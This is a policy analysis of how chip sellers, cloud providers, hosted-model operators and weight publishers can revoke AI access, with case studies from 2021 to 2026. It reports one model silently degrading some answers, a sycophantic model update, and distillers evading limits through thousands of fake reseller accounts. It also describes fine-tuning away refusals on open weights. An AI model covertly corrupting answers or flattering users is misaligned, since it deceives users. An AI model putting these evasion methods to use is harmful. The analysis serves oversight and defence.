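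Customers have several ways around them. Tan mentions shell companies that hide the owner, virtual private networks that hide a user's location, and training work divided among several data centres so that no one sees its full size. The rule partly covers the last of these. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to the combined computing of "linked" data centres, those networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. A single large training run needs constant communication among its chips, so spreading it over several sites may well count as linking them. But a customer could run separate copies of a finished model in five unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold in each, and no operator would see the total.

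Knowing a customer's identity is not always enough either. Stan reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs large recommendation systems and also trains language models, and it can use the same kinds of chip for both. To apply the exemption, a provider has to find out what such a customer is using the chips for, but providers generally say they do not monitor this. The exemption lets ordinary businesses keep their service, but a determined customer could plausibly claim it while training language models.

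Cloud providers are best placed to notice a suspicious customer, but they also profit from keeping it. Most of this checking would fall to them because BIS already struggles to police hardware exports, as Tan points out. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). This would help providers that want to report a customer, but it would do little about those that prefer not to look for misuse.

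### The Remote Access Security Act

For years, American export controls did not cover renting chips through the cloud because of how officials defined an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally import a chip could therefore use the same chip over the internet. The 2018 law behind the controls did not settle the matter, since it does not explicitly mention remote access, as Senator Dave McCormick's office notes in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

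The November rule closes only part of this gap because it covers only chips that leave the United States. Chips that an American company buys and installs in Virginia are never exported, and Tan explains that BIS has few means of restricting who uses them remotely. A customer who rents those chips from Shanghai is mostly outside BIS's power.

The Remote Access Security Act would bring both kinds of rental under export law. The Congressional Research Service summary in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item under US jurisdiction. BIS would have to write rules before the act could cut anyone off. Providers would then have to verify their customers and could face civil and criminal penalties.

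The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The bill had still passed only the House when the Associated Press described it on 16 November 2026. Unless the Senate passes it, alone or as part of a larger bill, before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

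Opponents have some good arguments against using the new power to ban rentals outright. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) advised against a general control on cloud access for entities in China as infeasible and possibly harmful. Tan adds that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, and that American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese developers from their use of American clouds. Tan also says the government could use a cut-off only once, because Chinese companies would then switch permanently to their own chips.

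That last argument is a reason for caution about using the power, not about having it. The US government could end rentals from data centres on American soil more reliably than any other arrangement, if it had the legal authority. Under the act, BIS could license these rentals for short periods, require customer checks and keep the right to stop them. An immediate ban would send customers to offshore providers, over which Washington has less control, or to Chinese hardware, over which it has none.

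### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, September 2025

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the archive was in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

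Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions and kept its other contracts with the ministry, including its cybersecurity work. Smith also said that the company had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records. Microsoft could have stopped the service at any time, but it did not know what the service was used for until journalists reported it.

Microsoft acted 50 days after the first report, and by then the archive was gone. The Guardian reported that it held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit had moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August story. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An archive of that size is about 40,000 times as large as the model in the training example and would take more than a week to send at 100 gigabits per second. If a customer can move that much data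 out before the provider acts, a provider should expect any customer with a few hours' warning to move a model out.

The revocation ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, as its protesting employees had demanded. It probably did much less to stop the surveillance itself, because the unit kept its recordings and had another supplier in mind.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara said Microsoft had acted without notice and blocked its access to its own data and to software it had paid for.

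Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, about eight days after suspending them. The case concerned office software rather than rented chips, but in both cases the provider controls the account through which the customer reaches its files. Restoring access was technically easy because Microsoft still had the data and only had to reopen the accounts.

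There is no sign that Nayara had moved anything beforehand. During the suspension it turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for email, according to Reuters. Employees could then send new messages but still couldn't read their old ones. The refinery had no reason to expect a cut-off and lost access to its records, while an intelligence unit that had been alerted by newspaper coverage kept its archive.

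Notice explains much of the difference. It gives an ordinary customer time to arrange a substitute, but it also gives a dangerous one time to export a model. A provider can reduce this conflict by treating computing and stored files separately. Its contract could allow it to stop the machines and block large transfers immediately, then release ordinary business records within a few days while it examines any models. The provider would need to know before an emergency which of a customer's files are models and which are business records.

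## Checking what the operator of a hosted model can take back

Users of a hosted model need the operator for every answer, while a customer who rents chips can leave with a trained model. The operator therefore has firmer control over further use than a chip seller or a cloud provider. Its control is weakest over the answers, which users can save, sell or use to train other models.

| Question | Answer for a hosted model |
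|---|---|
| How many users can a revocation reach? | Every account on the operator's servers, and accounts on partners' clouds if the partners cooperate |
| How fast does it work? | Within minutes of the decision, though finding the misuse may take months |
| What do the users keep? | Answers, finished software, knowledge of flaws, and models trained on the answers |
| How selectively can the provider cut access? | By account, organisation, country, function or model version, as far as the operator knows who is asking |
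| Who can order it? | The operator, or a government with power over it, as with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| What does it take to restore access? | Reopening the accounts, if the users still want them |

### Five levels of cut-off

As in cloud computing, each request comes from an identified account. The operator's software looks up the account, the organisation behind it and the country the request seems to come from, and checks which version of the model the user wants. It may also run the request and the answer through a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. The operator can refuse at any of these points.

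Closing one account is the mildest step, but its owner can open another. Cutting off an organisation works only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to it. A country-wide block usually starts with internet addresses and payment details, and can also take company ownership into account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

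An operator can also stop one kind of use without disconnecting the customer. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, describes an early case. In April 2021, OpenAI found that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on its GPT-3 model, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI let the game keep running but asked its makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter also caught harmless phrases, such as "8-year-old laptop".

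Anthropic tried a less visible version of this with Fable 5 in June 2026. It made the model give worse answers to some questions about AI development, such as the design of AI chips, without telling the user. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and he objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic backed down after researchers protested. The low estimate was little comfort because users couldn't tell whether they were affected. Someone who gets a subtly bad answer may never know there is anything to appeal, as they would after a refusal.

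An operator can easily withdraw a model version if it has kept an older one, and the withdrawal affects everyone who uses that version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Structured access means letting people use a model through an interface while the developer keeps the weights and decides what uses to allow. Shevlane developed the case for it from 42 interviews with AI researchers. Most of the interviews were about GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI eventually published, and GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API.

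Shevlane begins by observing that a model is both information and a tool. Publishing the weights releases the information permanently, and a developer can't publish only the harmless part, because the same weights can write a poem or a fraudulent email. With an API, people use the tool remotely, and the developer can judge each use separately. He compares ending someone's access to cancelling their keycard for a building.

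He also presents the API as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. The operator can see how people use the model, so it learns about harms earlier and can still change the rules in response. It can therefore offer its best model at once and refine the permitted uses later.

Shevlane recognises that an operator may hesitate to use this power because banning a use it previously allowed disrupts paying customers. He also points out that OpenAI controlled GPT-3 but not the ideas behind it, and several Chinese groups soon built similar models.

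The operator also can't see its users perfectly. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help blog posts and passed them off as human work. Porr had no account, so a doctoral student ran his requests for him. One post reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr chose to stop after two weeks. Nothing in the text looked like misuse, and the account belonged to someone else. Structured access works best when the operator can see the harm in the request itself.

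### More users, weaker intervention

An operator may have the power to block users but be unable to use it well. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of people with access affects how well the operator can manage risks and step in. Wider access benefits more people but also admits more who mean harm, and the operator has to monitor all of them. Wrongful refusals can drive users away, and competition pushes companies towards wider and easier access.

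In March 2021, GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to Shevlane. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 in an eight-hour day, so checking everything by hand would have taken 37,500 readers. Operators therefore depend on classifiers, and the number of mistakes grows with traffic. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, an operator with 10 million a day makes 10,000 mistakes a day, which a team of reviewers could handle. An operator with a billion a day makes a million mistakes, and has to automate appeals or loosen the classifier.

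High volume helps an operator recognise coordinated misuse. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks ordinary on its own, but when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, somebody is probably collecting training data.

### What the user still has afterwards

After an operator cuts off access to a model, the model's earlier answers stay useful only if people can use them without the model. A customer-service program that sends every question to the model stops working at once, but a program that the model wrote last week keeps running.

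An espionage case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows what an operator can and cannot take back by closing accounts. A group that Anthropic links to Russia used AI to build malware, a phishing platform and a tool for stealing saved passwords. Whenever security software detected the malware, the group had Claude modify it until the software no longer did. Closing the group's accounts stopped it from using Claude this way, which gave defenders a better chance of catching up unless the group switched to another model. But the finished tools still worked, and the group kept what it had stolen, including more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

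The group also found flaws in camera-streaming services that let it watch people's live feeds. It could keep exploiting the flaws until the services fixed them, so warning the services might prevent more harm than closing the group's account.

### Distillation

A user can also keep part of the model's ability through distillation, which means sending the model many questions, saving its answers and training a weaker model of their own to produce similar ones. The reasoning that the hosted model writes out before it answers is often the most useful training material.

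Distilling a hosted model need not take many answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train one of Alibaba's models further. Closing the researchers' account would not have removed any of these examples. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

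Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million requests and answers with Claude. It banned accounts it had identified, but the campaigns it reported in September were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
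| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 860,000. These are also one company's figures about its competitors, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much each model improved.

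The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew of it.

Some details in the advisory are wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released R1 and V3 by January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek versions, but neither American model was available by mid-2025.

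China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling distillation a common practice and a neutral technique. The spokesperson said American companies use it too, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had made a similar case to US officials in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

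The ministry is right that the technique is standard, and Anthropic and the US agencies accept this. They object to false accounts and breaches of the terms of service, which the ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address.

It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a plausible middle view. It argues that the gains are large for some abilities and small for others, and that most distillation is a fairly harmless way of cleaning up existing data.

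Even partial copying limits what an operator can undo by revoking access. Cutting off a rival stops it from learning from the next version of the model, but the rival keeps what it has learned from this one. The copy may also be less safe. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. In its own experiments, training on a leading model's answers helped a weaker model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the answers contained little about those subjects.

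### Resellers and false identities

Chinese companies reached Claude mainly through resellers, known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false names and stolen payment cards or keys. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first of Alibaba's two main pools, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

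Spreading the work across many accounts also makes each one look normal. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that copying GPT-3 through its API would require one of the company's biggest customers to deceive it. That is no longer true. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each, which a busy programming tool might need. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is too few for any reasonable usage limit to catch.

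Moonshot was passing its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as output from its Kimi model. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on an individual and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The customer was apparently unaware of using an American model that Anthropic refuses to sell in China.

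Some companies get a model's outputs without ever having access to the model, so the operator has no access to revoke. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries.

Stolen keys create a different difficulty, because to stop the thief the operator has to cancel a genuine customer's key and then help that customer reconnect. In one case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

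Identity checks are the obvious response, and Anthropic now requires them when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. They make false accounts more expensive but don't show what a customer who seems honest does with the answers. Solaiman and colleagues add that collecting personal data for these checks raises privacy concerns, and that regional blocks exclude people who would have used the model well.

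### Making copying slower and more expensive

An operator cannot recall an answer, so it has to limit what a copier collects before cutting off access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new measures have reduced the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%.

One measure is to show users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic tested how much this weakens a model trained to copy Claude. The model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, when trained on full reasoning records, and 71.8% when trained on summaries. The difference is useful to Anthropic, but someone copying Claude from summaries still gets a capable model.

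Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. At Alibaba's peak rate, a copier would collect about 70 exchanges from an account that lasts two hours, and would need more than 2 million such accounts to gather 151 million exchanges. A copier could collect more exchanges from each account, but the copying would then be easier to spot.

The reported reduction does not mean the problem is solved. It covers only the distillers Anthropic can detect, and Anthropic's own researchers found that distillation can bring large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Copiers can also switch to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities after running into its safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

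The defences burden Anthropic and its honest customers. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue, involving trillions of tokens (the word fragments by which it bills). Some developers had to change their software. Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has again charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, including those they block by mistake. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the suspicion were wrong, this would have the same drawback as Fable 5's silent limits.

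### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made a programming tool that offered several companies' models, including Claude. In spring 2025 news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power.

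Windsurf stopped offering those models to free users, looked for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and let some customers connect with their own Anthropic keys. The cut-off therefore reduced access to Claude on Windsurf but did not end it. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Cognition then bought the company and announced on 14 July that Windsurf's users again had full access to Claude.

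Anthropic reversed its selective revocation of Windsurf's access in about six weeks, and doing so was technically easy. But it had not accused Windsurf of misuse. The controls that let an operator stop a dangerous customer also let it pressure a commercial one, and customers who notice this have a reason to keep a substitute ready.

### Chinese-owned companies, September 2025

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries in other countries. On 5 September 2025 it barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu promptly offered to help Claude customers move to its own models.

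The rule could work well against a subsidiary that signed contracts in its own name. The 2026 figures show that it did not keep out the companies Anthropic was most worried about. Those companies might have taken even more without the rule, and it forced them to pay resellers and hide who they were. But hiding also made them harder to identify, and the ordinary businesses that obeyed the rule lost their access first.

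### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, though developers could still use the old model through the API. Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, although OpenAI had apparently expected them to welcome a better model. Some treated GPT-4o as a friend or confidant, and others had built their working routines around it.

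Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and did so within a week. He later said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again.

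OpenAI could remove or restore GPT-4o at any time, so the only obstacle to withdrawing it was users' attachment to it. The company could give in to them because it had withdrawn the model to simplify its product, not to respond to an emergency. If it had found a serious danger in GPT-4o, the same users would have been asking for the return of a model that it needed to keep offline. Advance notice makes a planned retirement easier for users, but an operator can't give two weeks' notice when it has to withdraw a model urgently.

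## Checking what a publisher of model weights can take back

People who download a model's weights run it on machines other than the publisher's, so the publisher can't refuse their requests as the operator of a hosted model could.

| Question | Answer for published weights |
|---|---|
| How many users can a revocation reach? | People who have not yet downloaded the file, and customers of hosting companies that cooperate |
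| How fast does it work? | Within minutes on the publisher's own page, over days or weeks on other sites, never for private copies |
| What do the users keep? | The whole model and any altered versions they have made |
| How selectively can the provider cut access? | Hardly at all; a licence can forbid certain uses, but someone has to find the violation and sue |
| Who can order it? | The publisher, a court or a government, with little effect on existing copies |
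| What does it take to restore access? | Posting the file again; people with copies never lost access |

### How a download ends the publisher's control

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has about 117 billion weights, which fit in a file of about 65 gigabytes. The file takes about nine minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Once downloaded, both models run without an internet connection, the larger on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller with only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

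A weights file contains no program that could check an account or receive an order to stop. A developer could put such a check in the software that runs the model, but users can choose other software. Researchers are working on encrypted weights that would run only with authorisation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model.

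The publisher also loses control of its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Tse and colleagues point out that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Separate filters that screen questions and answers are even easier to remove, since the user can choose not to run them. Once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, other people need no skill to use it.

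### Licences, takedown notices and later versions

A publisher can still take legal action, and its licence may require violators to delete their copies. But usually only the rights owner or its agent can enforce a licence, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. The owner must also find out who is breaking the terms. Google's terms for Gemma 3, one of its open-weight models, reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but nothing in the weights file would let Google do so remotely.

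Many publishers give up even the legal right to withdraw a model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use and grants copyright permission that OpenAI cannot revoke. Anyone who follows the licence's few conditions can lawfully keep using and sharing the model, even if OpenAI later regrets the release.

A takedown notice is a request that a website remove material that infringes copyright. It suits a leaked model better than a published one, because the owner of a leaked model never allowed the copying. Hosting sites can also remove models under their own rules. Uploading requires an account, so the sites mostly know who uploads files, and Partnership on AI therefore expects enforcement to work better against uploaders than downloaders. Some sites run models for customers on their own servers and can cut off those customers' access, as the operator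 of any hosted model can.

The publisher can also withhold its next model. Like a chip maker that refuses further orders, it would then have some influence over companies that want improvements, but none over a user who is content with the model already released.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get by torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

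On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent a takedown notice to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Meta named one project, llama-dl, which helped people download the model, and said that most or all of other users' copies of the project also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. Meta also complained to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, writing for Hugging Face, invited Meta and the uploader to discuss the request in public.

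These notices removed convenient ways to find LLaMA, but the torrents and the copies on people's computers remained. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The notices may have had more effect on businesses, which had no licence for the leaked file and would have taken a legal risk by building a product on it. In July Meta published the weights of its next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so most businesses no longer had a reason to use the leaked one.

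The leak also shows how easily restrictions on downloads can fail. If a developer gives a file to 1,000 approved researchers, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 63%.

### WizardLM-2, April 2024

On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, a family of language models that it described as competitive with the best hosted ones. Microsoft deleted the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team apologised the next day, explaining that it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, a model's tendency to produce abusive or offensive text (statement reproduced by Android Authority).

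Several people had already downloaded the weights and reposted them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for customers, had added WizardLM-2 to its service just before the withdrawal. It kept the model available and ran its own toxicity tests. OctoAI could have ended customers' access to it at any time but saw no need to.

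One of the reposted copies, *WizardLM-2-8x22B* on Hugging Face, was still online in July 2026, and its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Some of those were probably automated, so there may be far fewer users. The page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which would make it hard for Microsoft to object to the copying.

The announcement had also named a version with 70 billion weights, which Microsoft had not yet posted and does not appear to have posted since. The withdrawal worked completely only for this version, because nobody outside Microsoft had downloaded it.

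Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, so its continued availability probably did little harm. But Microsoft was too late to take the weights back even though it discovered its mistake within hours, about as fast as any publisher could hope to.

### Gemma, October and November 2025

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Google also ran Gemma on its own servers and let people try it in AI Studio, a website for developers. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, invented an accusation and linked to news articles that didn't exist.

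Google announced on 31 October that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio "to prevent confusion", VentureBeat reported. It kept the model available through its API, and the weights stayed available for download. Google explained, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use Google had never intended.

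Removing Gemma from AI Studio was a reasonable response to that problem, since most people who want a quick answer won't download a model and set it up. But it didn't solve the problem Blackburn raised. In a letter of 21 November she pointed out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications and tools, and that "the model that produced the defamatory content has not been contained". Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025) puts the number of people who had downloaded Gemma at more than 200 million. That figure is more likely a count of downloads, because one person or program can download a model many times.

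Blackburn told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. Google could have shut down Gemini, its main hosted model, but she said Gemini did not invent the accusation when asked the same question. Google could not have shut down Gemma, and a corrected version of it would help only the developers who chose to install it.

Google may also have later withdrawn part of its hosted service. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that Gemma 3 models had stopped responding through the API while Gemma 4 still worked. Anyone who needed Gemma 3 could still run a downloaded copy.

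### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Since a publisher can't correct a release afterwards, it has to look for serious problems beforehand. OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025, but on 11 July Sam Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo quotes. His colleague Aidan Clark added that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks late.

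Before release, developers had usually tested whether a model refused harmful requests. This reveals little about a model with open weights, because an attacker can retrain it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At an assumed $2 an hour per H100 chip, a million dollars buys about 500,000 chip-hours, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI had originally used to train gpt-oss-120b.

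The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it lost none of its general ability. The team then trained separate versions for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking, with 264 practice challenges. It compared the results with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

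On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.

Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The model already complied with every hacking request and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

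OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near its level. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without advancing the frontier much. They had not retrained the competing models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they used fairly little data and simple tools.

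The non-profit evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight, probably because METR regarded one as only partly addressed. In that one, METR asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the tests seriously, but outsiders still can't check what result would have stopped the release.

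METR also notes that a biology start-up with more money might retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. The tests did not cover this possibility, and a publisher cannot control such later versions. Attackers also have years to try methods developed after the release, whereas OpenAI's testers had only a few weeks.

### The open-weight framework of November 2026

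Tse and colleagues turn this kind of testing into a general procedure. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also called Zhipu. Z.AI publishes weights, so it has an interest in keeping open release respectable, but their framework is stricter than what most companies do.

It asks developers to judge a model by the most a well-funded opponent could get out of it. It also asks them to set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a hosted model, because they can't exclude anyone or intervene once the weights are public. The assessment covers who might misuse the model, where people might run it and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once defenders have fixed the software flaws it can find.

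The result places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone the developer may publish, provided that even versions without safeguards would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone it should restrict access or widen it in stages, as Z.AI did in 2026 when it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. In the red zone it should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosting sites and defenders.

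The framework leaves the final judgement to the developer and gives no number at which a model changes zone, so two companies could apply it honestly and disagree. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says such disagreements arise partly because evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. He proposes that they specify the attacker's skills, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. This would make results easier to compare, but developers would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Zhang also quotes the computer scientist David Krueger's warning that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

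Some precautions do survive publication. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model what was removed, whereas a model trained only to refuse still has the knowledge. Tse and colleagues regard this filtering as one of the most durable defences available. But when OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without the halving. This doesn't refute the case for filtering, since half of a large dataset may still teach a model most of what the whole contains. But a developer should test whether its filtering worked before relying on it. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document.

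### When the loss of control matters less

The largest models need hardware that few people own. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which nearly fills the combined memory of eight H200 chips. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-funded groups. But renting lowers this barrier. An eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, assuming $3 per chip-hour, though the cloud provider could end the rental if it discovered the misuse. Fine-tuning a model of this size takes more equipment and skill than running it, but only one group has to do it and share the result.

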